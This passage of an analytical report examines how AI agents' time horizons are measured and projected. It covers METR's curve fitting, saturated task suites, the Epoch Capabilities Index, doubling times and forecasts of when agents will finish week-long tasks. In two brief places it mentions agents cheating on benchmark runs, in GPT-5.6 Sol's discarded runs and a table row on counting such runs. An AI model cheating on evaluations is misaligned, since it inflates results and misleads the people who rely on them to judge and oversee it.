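Here S_max is the level where the curve flattens, t_mid is the time at which the agent reaches half that level, and β is the steepness. This log-sigmoid curve has the same shape as METR's logistic, but it rises with the agent's running time, while METR's falls with the time humans take to complete the task.

The curve explains 99.8% of the variation in the average score over 12 hours, and a curve fitted to only the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within about one point out of 100. This makes the curve useful for deciding whether to extend a run. It is weaker evidence for a law of learning, because a best-so-far score can't fall, averaging many tasks removes most of the irregularities, and three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. The 72-hour version covers only 18 tasks and two models.

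A pass rate at 12 hours can't show whether an agent is still improving. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose 6.7 points between the second and fourth hours but only 0.4 between the tenth and twelfth, so another two hours would probably add little.

A longer run also gives an agent more chances to succeed by luck, so the team compared one 12-hour run with the best of six separate two-hour runs. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 in the continuous run and 36.1 with restarts. Keeping its earlier work and feedback clearly helped, but the 6.9-point gap doesn't measure learning alone, because a restart also throws away unfinished work.

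Forgetting also doesn't seem to have been the main limit in these runs. Opus 4.8 scored higher with a million-token context window than with a 200,000-token one, but the gap narrowed slightly, from 5.8 points at two hours to 4.4 at twelve. If lost information did more damage in longer runs, the gap should have grown.

*EdgeBench* also reports that learning speed, measured as the points gained in two hours on 18 tasks where models had similar first scores, doubles about every three months. It rose about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. But an agent that writes better code will gain more points from the same feedback, so the measure reflects coding skill as well as learning. The trend also can't continue for long on this measure, because scores can't exceed 100.

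### When short tests are enough

If an agent's success rate on a long task were just the product of its success rates on the stages, short tests of the stages would predict the long-task rate at least as well as full runs do. Suppose a task has 100 equally hard stages, and an agent passes 990 of 1,000 separate stage tests. Its predicted success rate on the whole task is 37%, with a 95% interval of 16% to 62%. Ten full runs would involve about as much work, and if the agent passed four of them, the interval would be wider, from 12% to 74%. The short tests would also show which stages need improvement.

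Full runs are worth their cost when the stages affect one another. Only a full run requires an agent to build on its own flawed code, notice evidence against an earlier decision, or apply feedback from its first attempt to its tenth. A designer with a limited budget could therefore test individual stages often and run fewer tasks from start to finish, then add full runs for the kinds of task where the two sets of results differ.

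## Reading results near the top of the scale

When an agent passes most of the longest tasks in a suite, its 50% time horizon is close to or beyond the length of those tasks, and a few results determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. This happened on METR's chart in 2026 with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Claude Mythos Preview in May.

### How a few failures fix the estimate

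Suppose that an agent's curve has a steepness b of 0.6, and that the only evidence about its horizon is one attempt at each of ten 16-hour tasks:

| Tasks passed | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
| 6 of 10 | 26 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 43 hours |
| 8 of 10 | 79 hours |
| 9 of 10 | 202 hours |
| 10 of 10 | No finite estimate |

The sixth pass adds 10 hours to the estimate, and the ninth adds 123. With ten passes, every increase in the horizon makes the curve fit slightly better, so there is no finite best estimate. Ten passes still set a lower bound, because an agent with less than a 74% chance of passing each task would pass all ten less than 5% of the time. The agent's horizon is therefore probably above 54 hours.

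These figures also depend on the curve's steepness, b. With b at 0.41, about the value for Opus 4.6, eight passes imply a horizon of 167 hours instead of 79. Real suites include shorter tasks that help estimate b, but results on those tasks then influence how far the curve extends past the long ones.

The longest tasks in TH1.1 take a person about 30 hours. Lee gives the example of repairing the control program of a four-wheeled robot that must follow curved paths while its wheels slip. With b at 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should pass 56% of such tasks, one with a 160-hour horizon 81%, and one with a 640-hour horizon 93%. On five tasks, the expected failures are about 2, 1 and 0.3, so a sixteenfold difference in the horizon changes the result by roughly two tasks.

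Running each task more often helps only a little, because agents tend to pass or fail a given task consistently. METR starts six independent runs of every task, but six runs each of five tasks provide much less information than one run each of 30 tasks.

### Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours, or 5, or 66

METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower end, and the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate. For Opus 4.5, on the same suite, the upper end was only 2.25 times the estimate.

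The interval is lopsided because of how the bootstrap resamples the tasks. Each resample leaves out any given task family about 37% of the time. If the agent's failures on three families of long tasks are all that keep the curve from extending to much longer tasks, about 5% of the resamples will contain none of the three. The upper limit of a 95% interval marks the top 2.5% of resamples, so it comes from resamples with almost no failures to limit the curve.

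METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours. (The 14.5-hour figure predates METR's correction of March 2026.) The gap between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

Many people nevertheless took the result as a sign that progress had sped up, because 12 hours was twice the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But if the real horizon of Opus 4.6 is 5 hours, it is slightly below GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6, and if it is 66 hours, the horizon grew elevenfold in two months. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models but that nobody can say by how much, so the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artifact.

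A rough calculation supports this reading. In two months, horizons would grow by half a doubling if they double every four months, and by one doubling if they double every two. To distinguish these rates, METR would have to detect a difference of half a doubling. The interval for Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard error of nearly one doubling, before counting any error in GPT-5.2's estimate. Part of the error cancels because both models attempted the same tasks, but a single pair of models would still be weak evidence for either rate.

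A change in the trend can be detected only with several models before and after it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three metrics, mostly in programming and mathematics. It finds none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but it warns that a change there would be hard to detect because the metric has only about a year of data from before reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering).

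### Claude Mythos Preview: at least 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR gave the model's 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours", according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is a best estimate, so the true value could be higher or lower. The figure for Mythos Preview is "at least" 16 hours because that is the point where METR stops trusting its suite. METR had explained in February that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. A suite built around such tasks can show that an agent has gone past them, but it provides little information about how far.

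A lower bound isn't enough to calculate a growth rate. If one model's result is 12 hours and the other's is "at least 16 hours", the increase could be 0.4 doublings (to 16 hours) or two (to 48 hours). If a chart plots both models as ordinary points, readers may measure the slope between them, even though it is meaningless.

Some coverage replaced the bound with a different claim. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that Mythos Preview completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours. Completing some tasks of that length would not have been new, since an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a success curve as steep as Opus 4.6's should already pass about 46% of them.

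The 80% horizon is a better guide for a model this strong, because it falls where the suite still has many tasks. Naam gives it as 4 hours for Mythos Preview, against about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6. This increase of 1.8 doublings is good evidence of real improvement, but its size is less certain because Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR changed those failures to successes, the 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 rose above two hours, which would leave less than one doubling between the models.

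A lower bound can still be enough to answer a question. *Think Fast* measures time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction, based on data up to April 2026, was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra then nearly saturated the suite. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* places the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range covers almost three doublings, but even its lower end is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

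The method behind that range shows how much an estimate near the ceiling can depend on assumptions. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the suite's 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. According to the same post, this makes the S-shaped curve fit less well. To get a rough estimate, the team added ten invented benchmarks that would take humans longer. The results on these are assumed, so they can constrain the curve but can't show where the model would start to fail. AISI's independent estimate of about 30 minutes is more reassuring, although it used only mathematics.

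### METR's longer suite

Only real tasks that agents fail can put an upper limit on estimates of their horizons. Lee suggests tasks of 40, 80 and 160 hours, which he thinks would keep the benchmark useful for at least two more years. Such tasks are hard to get because METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to attempt one.

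On 20 November 2026, METR published results from TH2, its suite of much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but that models are weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and "a work week" could describe very different agents depending on the success rate, so anyone relying on them should take the success rate and the interval from the report by Kinniment and colleagues. If "a work week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the 80% horizon is probably between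 four and eight hours, given how steeply success rates fell with task length across METR's earlier results.

TH2 can support an estimate of a 40-hour horizon only if agents often fail tasks well above 40 hours. With b at 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should pass about 35% of 80-hour tasks and 23% of 160-hour tasks. If its actual pass rates fall this way, the suite includes tasks on both sides of its ability. If it still passes half of the longest tasks, 40 hours is another lower bound. Readers can check this in the report's appendix on time-horizon diagnostics by comparing the curve with the pass rates for each range of task lengths and counting the tasks behind each rate.

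Those tasks are still needed with more flexible curves. Fithian converts human time into difficulty for AI with a spline, a curve made of joined pieces, and finds that it predicts results on unseen data better than METR's straight-line conversion. Past the longest task, however, there is no data to fit, so the spline's shape depends on the rule the analyst chose for extending it.

The 3.6-month figure may also combine results from two suites, a problem METR faced when it replaced TH1. METR measured only 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier again, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the harness. The new estimates mostly fell within the old intervals, which is reassuring, but those intervals were wide.

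Even a modest mismatch between suites can distort a recent trend. Suppose one model has a 12-hour horizon on the old suite, and another, released seven months later, has a 40-hour horizon on the new one. That implies a doubling every four months. If the new suite makes every agent's horizon 1.5 times longer, the real doubling time is about six months. Measuring several models on both suites would reveal such a shift, if their horizons lie well inside the range of each. Models like Mythos Preview are poorly suited to this comparison because their horizon on the old suite is only a bound.

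### Joining many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI deals with saturation by combining benchmarks instead of extending one. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. Leaving aside points that a model could get by guessing, the expected score s is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

The slope determines how quickly scores rise once models approach the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI chooses all the values together so that the formula matches the scores of around 200 models as closely as possible.

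Models that have taken two tests link the tests to each other. Take two benchmarks with a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of the first to zero:

| Model | Score on benchmark A | Score on benchmark B | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 12% | 0 |
| Second | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Third | Not run | 88% | 4 |

The first two models' scores show that benchmark B is 2 units harder than A. This puts the third model on the same scale even though nobody ran it on A. The formula predicts that it would score 98% there. When A saturates, evaluators can use B to keep measuring models on the same scale.

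METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take humans, while the ECI infers it from how well AI models do. Epoch AI therefore doesn't have to time anyone, and a benchmark that is unexpectedly easy for AI gets a low difficulty. But every new score can slightly change the estimates for older models.

METR's November report also has its own model, MCI, and describes the method in a separate appendix. A reader who wants to compare MCI with the ECI can check the appendix to see which results go into it and whether human times or AI scores determine the task difficulties. If AI scores determine them, MCI's units are as arbitrary as those of Epoch AI's index, and a gain of ten on one index can't be compared with a gain of ten on the other. If human times determine them, errors in the estimated lengths of TH2's longest tasks carry over into MCI.

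The ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability, which Epoch AI calls an oversimplification. A developer that trains hard on programming raises its model's scores on programming benchmarks, and the index counts part of that gain as general ability. The error is larger if many of the benchmarks involve programming. The index is also limited by the tests it is built from. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

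The units are hard to interpret because the formula does not fix their size or the zero point. The predicted scores would stay the same if Epoch AI multiplied every ability and difficulty by 25 and divided every slope by 25, or if it added 100 to every ability and difficulty. So "twice the ability" has no meaning on this scale, but "twice last year's gain" does if one accepts the S-curve.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* also objects to that last step. It argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, since a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in capability, or the reverse. If so, benchmark scores can't show whether progress is speeding up. For example, Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. If a point near the top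 of that index represents a smaller improvement than a point lower down, progress sped up by less than that, or not at all.

The objection is mathematically correct, because a different S-curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. It matters less where the units agree with a measure outside the benchmarks. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so ten points would mean tasks four times as long. If this holds over a wide range, a steady rise in the index means a steady rate of doubling. But the rule comes from models that METR has measured. Naam also reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Those lengths are at or beyond the end of TH1.1's range, so the estimate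 assumes that the rule still holds where METR had no tasks to test it.

A change in the pace of progress shows up sooner in an index than in a time horizon, because an index uses more data. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a twofold speedup within two to three months. But the simulated speedup was abrupt, and a gradual one would take longer to detect.

Epoch AI has since rebuilt the index as a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible values for each quantity and narrows it as scores come in. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that this gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Readers can ask how likely it is that one model is better than another, instead of checking whether two intervals overlap. The Bayesian method also gives a finite estimate for a model that passes everything, but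 the upper end of its range comes mostly from the starting assumptions. A finite interval at the top of the index therefore doesn't prove that the benchmarks can still measure improvement.

### Signs that a suite is exhausted

Designers should look at the remaining failures first. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from law to astronomy, has errors in about 6.5% of its questions, so a legitimate score can't go much above 93%. Lee notes that leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 and that AI companies have stopped reporting the results. If skilled people recheck the tasks that the best agent failed and find most of them faulty, the suite no longer measures that agent's ability.

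In a time-horizon suite, broken long tasks can hide the fact that an agent has exhausted the suite, because the failures they cause keep the estimate finite. In the example of the ten 16-hour tasks, eight passes gave a horizon of 79 hours. If one of the two failures came from a broken task, the agent has passed eight of nine, and the estimate rises to 177 hours. If both did, the agent has passed all eight working tasks, and the estimate has no upper limit.

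Readers can check whether an interval is lopsided without access to the tasks by dividing the upper limit by the estimate and the estimate by the lower limit. If the first ratio is much larger, the suite has too few failures at the top of the scale. For Opus 4.6, the ratios were 5.5 and 2.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating runs discarded, the upper limit was 160 times the estimate of 71 hours.

The ranking needs a separate check, because two agents with wide intervals can still differ clearly on the tasks they share. An evaluator can leave out one task family at a time, recalculate both horizons and see whether the order changes. If removing any one of several families puts the second-placed agent first, the evaluator can't use the suite to rank the two.

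A model's absence from a chart is weaker evidence. In early September, METR's page still listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as having no time horizon. METR publishes an estimate once the model is public and it can stand behind the number, so a missing estimate may mean the suite was too easy. But an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR says it doesn't have the capacity to measure every model.

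Replacing a saturated suite costs more each time because the new tasks have to be harder. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* says many academics were shocked in 2024 that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000. The post also describes a case where no test provided an upper bound, so researchers were asked instead, and they judged that Claude could not completely take over a junior remote research job at Anthropic.

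## Projecting when agents will complete week-long tasks

METR predicts when agents will reach a given task length by plotting the time horizons of leading models against their release dates and extending a line through them. The projected date depends on which years the line covers, because METR's data give doubling times from 89 to 197 days, and on whether "a week" means 40 working hours or the full 168 hours of a calendar week.

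### The straight line and its alternatives

Kwa and colleagues assume that the horizon H of the best available models doubles every D days. On a logarithmic scale, this gives a straight line,

log₂ H = a + x / D,

where x is the release date in days and a sets the line's height. They choose a and D by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the models' horizons. Only frontier models count, so a small, cheap model doesn't flatten the trend. The time T that agents need to get from a horizon of H to a task length of L is then

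T = D × log₂(L / H).

METR compared the exponential trend, which is a straight line on a log scale, with two alternatives, using models released up to March 2025. In a linear trend, horizons gain the same number of minutes every year. In a hyperbolic trend, they grow faster and faster until they reach infinity on a particular date. Both fit much worse. METR also rejected a logistic trend, which would eventually level off, because horizons haven't slowed down yet and tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from this chart, but it doesn't show that there is none.

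### Doubling times and what moves them

| Suite | Models released | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.1, with TH1 values for the oldest models | Since 2019 | 196.5 days | Not given | 3.6 times |
| TH1 | Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6 times |
| TH1.1 | Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 107 to 161 | 6.9 times |
| TH1 | Since 2024 | 108.9 days | Not given | 10 times |
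| TH1.1 | Since 2024 | 88.6 days | Not given | 17 times |
| TH2 | Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | See METR's report | 10 times |

All but the last row come from METR's January 2026 update. The last row's figure of 3.6 months comes second-hand from Faisal, who was reporting results that Kinniment and colleagues published. It is slower than the 88.6 days (about 2.9 months) that METR had already measured for models since 2024, so it isn't evidence of a new acceleration, although the two suites may not be comparable.

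The projection depends most on which years of data are used to fit the trend. A short period can reveal a recent change, but it contains few models, so one unusual result can shift the trend. Suppose five models come out at equal intervals over two years while horizons double every 131 days. If the last model's horizon is too high by one doubling, the fitted doubling time drops to 114 days. With 12 models over seven years, the same error lowers the fitted doubling time only from 196 days to 190.

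Estimates for a single year are even less stable. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Kwa and colleagues had calculated 143 days for models released in 2024. Greenblatt's 2025 figure implies a sharp speedup compared with his own 2024 estimate, but almost no change compared with theirs.

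The post-2023 doubling time also fell, from 165 to 131 days, when METR replaced its TH1 task suite with TH1.1. Besides the new tasks, random noise and a smaller set of models may have contributed. The horizons of older models went down and those of newer models went up, which made the trend line steeper. For example, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are 5.7 doublings apart on TH1 and 6.5 on TH1.1. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 about 32 months after that version of GPT-4, so these two models alone give a doubling time of about 172 days on TH1 and 151 days on TH1.1.

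The new estimate of 131 days is within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR warns against taking much reassurance from this. The interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas TH1.1 kept 155 of TH1's 170 tasks, some in revised form. Changing only some of the tasks therefore moved the estimate almost to the bottom of the range METR expected from replacing all of them.

Other corrections have mattered less. Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days (interval 104 to 158) for the post-2023 trend after METR fixed its curve-fitting mistake in March 2026. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the human times also changed doubling times by less than 10%.

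### From 12 hours to a week

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours. A working week of 40 hours is log₂(40/12) = 1.74 doublings longer. At the three TH1.1 rates, agents would reach a 40-hour horizon about 154, 227 or 341 days after that release, in July 2026, September 2026 or January 2027.

A calendar week has 168 hours, which is 3.81 doublings from 12 hours. Kwa and colleagues count 167 working hours as a month, so headlines about "week-long" and "month-long" tasks could refer to almost the same task length.

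The starting point is also uncertain, since the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours:

| Starting horizon and target | Doublings | At 88.6 days | At 130.8 days | At 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours to 40 hours | 1.74 | July 2026 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| 5 hours to 40 hours | 3.00 | October 2026 | March 2027 | September 2027 |
| 66 hours to 40 hours | None | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |
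| 12 hours to 168 hours | 3.81 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 5 hours to 168 hours | 5.07 | April 2027 | November 2027 | October 2028 |

For nearby targets, the starting horizon matters more than the doubling time. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is half the estimate, every projected date is one doubling time later, or 131 days at the middle rate. A 20% error in the doubling time moves the 40-hour date by only 45 days. The two errors have equal effects after five doublings, when the horizon has grown from 12 hours to 384, and beyond that the doubling time matters more. Better measurements of today's models would therefore help most in forecasting week-long tasks, while a better estimate of the trend would help more with year-long ones.

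Starting from the newest model can also bias the projection. Lee notes that Opus 4.6 lies above the earlier trend line, and models that look unusually good are more likely to have been overestimated by chance. Starting instead from Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes on the original calculation, at 131 days per doubling gives December 2026 for a 40-hour task, rather than September. Extending the fitted line avoids choosing between the two models, because it averages over the measurement errors of all the models.

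Some of these dates have passed. According to Faisal's account of the November results, models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the same month that the 131-day projection reaches a 40-hour horizon. The agreement is encouraging, but the projection used TH1.1 and the result comes from TH2. The projection's starting points also ranged from 5 to 66 hours, so some version of it was likely to match whatever METR found.

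### The same week at 80% reliability

For an 80% success rate, the best starting point is Naam's figure of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. Going from 4 to 40 hours takes 3.32 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, that is a little over 13 months, so agents would reach 40 hours around June 2027. Starting from 3.1 hours would take 3.69 doublings, or about 15 months. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 196.5 days, agents starting from 4 hours would reach 40 hours in February 2028.

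The projection for 80% reliability assumes that 80% horizons double as fast as 50% horizons. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 and 207 days for the two, so the trends were almost parallel through early 2025. If the 50% horizon is r times as long as the 80% horizon and the doubling time is D, agents reach a given task length at 80% reliability D × log₂ r later than at 50%. With r = 5, a typical value in the original data, and a doubling time of 131 days, the delay is about 10 months. With r = 10, roughly the ratio for Opus 4.6, it is about 14 months. If r keeps growing, the 80% horizon is growing more slowly than the 50% horizon that is usually charted, and the projection for 80% is too early.

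### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that the 50% horizon would exceed one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That might be too late, because OpenAI's o3 was already above the long-run trend by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in May 2025 that the trend behind this projection had little to do with AI that can replace most workers, and that it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The first point still holds, but the second depended on a seven-month doubling time, and later models have improved faster than that.

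Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, possibly reaching an 8-hour horizon by August. Cotra published a forecast with a median and a range in January 2026. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, with a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read that curve's value for the end of 2025.

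| Forecast | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fast scenario discussed by Greenblatt | 8 hours at 50% by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, about 12 hours in February 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, as the commenter read it | 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2025 | 25 minutes in August 2025, 70 minutes in February 2026, 4 hours in May 2026 |
| Cotra | 24 hours at 50% by the end of 2026, probably between 15 and 40 | About 12 hours in February 2026, about a working week reported in November |
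| Kwa and colleagues | 167 hours at 50% between mid-2028 and mid-2031 | Not yet due |

The fast scenarios were wrong about 2025, but not by much. After GPT-5's result, the commenter called its 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve and doubted that any model would reach eight times that length within the year. The commenter was right about 2025. But the 80% horizon reached 4 hours about four months after the date on the curve, so GPT-5's result was weaker evidence against the curve than it seemed.

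Progress has since fallen further behind *AI 2027*, because the scenario's predicted curve keeps getting steeper. Naam writes that the scenario had agents completing tasks of several months by November 2026. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months after May, it would have reached about 14 hours by then. Reaching two working months, or 334 hours, would take another 4.6 doublings, which is more than 16 months at the same pace.

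Another commenter in the thread checked *AI 2027*'s forecast for SWE-bench Verified. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% by about the end of August 2025, but the best models had reached around 75%. OpenAI's audit later implied that no model could legitimately score above about 83.6%, so the forecast's accuracy depended on the benchmark's faults as well as on AI progress.

Cotra's forecast started from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised her median to 24 in case the trend had sped up. By March, she considered this much too conservative. Reaching 40 hours, the upper end of her range, by the end of the year requires three doublings in 13 months, or one every 134 days. That rate is close to the post-2023 trend, which METR published two weeks after her forecast. If the reported working week is a 50% horizon,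 it is at the upper end of her range, and her main mistake was to give too much weight to the years before 2023.

The projection for month-long tasks now looks too late as well. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, all three TH1.1 rates lead to a 167-hour horizon between January 2027 and February 2028. Only the slowest rate, starting from about 5 hours, gives a date within the range that Kwa and colleagues projected. These forecasters have erred in both directions, but those who extended the long-run trend have so far predicted slower progress than occurred.

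### Reasons to expect a faster trend

The main argument for acceleration is that AI now helps to develop AI. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarizes the results. On Anthropic's capability index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. If AI use accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

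This is the most direct evidence available, because METR had access to information about training and computing power, results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the estimate is about 1.7 without the most recent internal models, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

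METR lists several ways its own figure could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks. Outsiders can't weigh these possibilities properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it would help other AI developers.

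Naam is more sceptical about the cause. He thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much AI contributed.

A speedup in the index also doesn't necessarily mean an equal speedup in time horizons. If Anthropic's 1.9-fold speedup applied to time horizons across the whole frontier, a doubling time of 89 days would fall to about 47. The doubling time reported in November was much longer, at 3.6 months (about 110 days). Although that figure may average over a longer period and covers public models from several companies, the evidence doesn't yet justify dividing METR's doubling time by 1.9.

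Several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's study. *Quickly, There's No Time* describes new forecasts from the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very rapid progress soon. The post gives a somewhat under 50% chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. These forecasts don't independently confirm one another, since they all respond to the same study.

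The other argument is that each doubling of task length may require fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-minute to one-hour tasks requires many new skills, such as planning and debugging. An agent that can manage a month-long project may need few new skills for a two-month one, because it can already keep records, check its work and recover from mistakes. If so, later doublings should come more easily, and horizons would grow superexponentially. The shrinking doubling times in METR's data are consistent with this, but also with a single change of pace around 2024, when developers began to train models to reason at length.

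Whether progress is exponential or superexponential barely affects when agents will reach a 40-hour working week, so week-long tasks are a poor test of which is happening. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. Agents would then get from 12 to 40 hours in 219 days, compared with 227 if every doubling took 131 days. They would reach 168 hours, a full calendar week, about two months sooner, and their time horizon would become infinite after 3.6 years.

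### Reasons to expect a slower trend

Some forecasters think that horizons have grown quickly since 2024 because of a temporary surge in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. At first, reinforcement learning used so little computing power that developers could greatly increase it without adding much to the total. If it uses 1% as much as the rest of training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing power, it can grow only as fast as computing power as a whole, and horizons might return to doubling every six or seven months.

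Greenblatt's account of 2025 gives this argument some support. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning that year, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Ord has raised a similar concern about the computing power models use while working on a task. If recent gains came mainly from letting models compute for longer, progress will slow when the extra computation becomes too expensive.

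A limit on total computing power would come later. Over the long run, the computing power used for training grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons did. Continuing at that pace beyond 2030 could cost trillions of dollars. That cost is a serious objection to extending the trend to year-long tasks in the 2030s, but all the projections above for a working week end by early 2028.

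METR found no evidence at Anthropic of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. A slowdown starting now would hardly affect the projection for 40-hour tasks at 50% reliability, because agents may already have reached that level. At 80% reliability, returning to a doubling time of 196.5 days would move the projected date from mid-2027 to early 2028.

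### Making the claim checkable

"Agents will do week-long tasks by 2027" could be true or false depending on choices that the sentence leaves open. At 131 days per doubling, each choice can move the date by most of a year or more:

| Left open | Possible readings | Difference in date |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a week | 40 or 168 hours | 9 months |
| Success rate | 50% or 80% | 10 to 14 months |
| "By 2027" | Before the year begins or before it ends | 12 months |
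| Whose hours | A newcomer's or a maintainer's | 10 to 18 months |
| Runs with cheating | Failures or successes, as for GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 months |

METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so a task that takes a maintainer 40 hours might take a newcomer 200 to 720 hours. The row on whose hours are counted uses this finding.

The claim must also name the tasks, because a forecast about TH2 can come true while agents fail much shorter tasks elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 35% of its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 13% in March. The budget needs a limit too, in tokens or dollars per attempt, because otherwise a developer could meet the target with a run that costs more than hiring a person for the week. Forecasters should also specify whether unreleased models count, since METR's trend uses models' announcement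 dates, and companies have better models internally before then.

A usable forecast might read, "By 31 December 2027, a publicly available model will have an 80% horizon of at least 40 hours on TH2, with cheating counted as failure and no more than $5,000 spent per attempt." The forecaster should also specify whether only the best estimate must reach 40 hours or the lower end of the interval must as well.

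Even with good tasks, the confidence interval for an agent's horizon can be wide. Suppose evaluators give an agent one attempt at each of 20 40-hour tasks and it passes ten. The best estimate of its 50% horizon is 40 hours. But the 95% interval for its success rate is 27% to 73%, which corresponds to horizons from about 13 to 125 hours on a curve with a steepness b of 0.6. If horizons double every 131 days, agents would take more than a year to progress from the bottom of that range to the top.

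## From benchmark tasks to ordinary work

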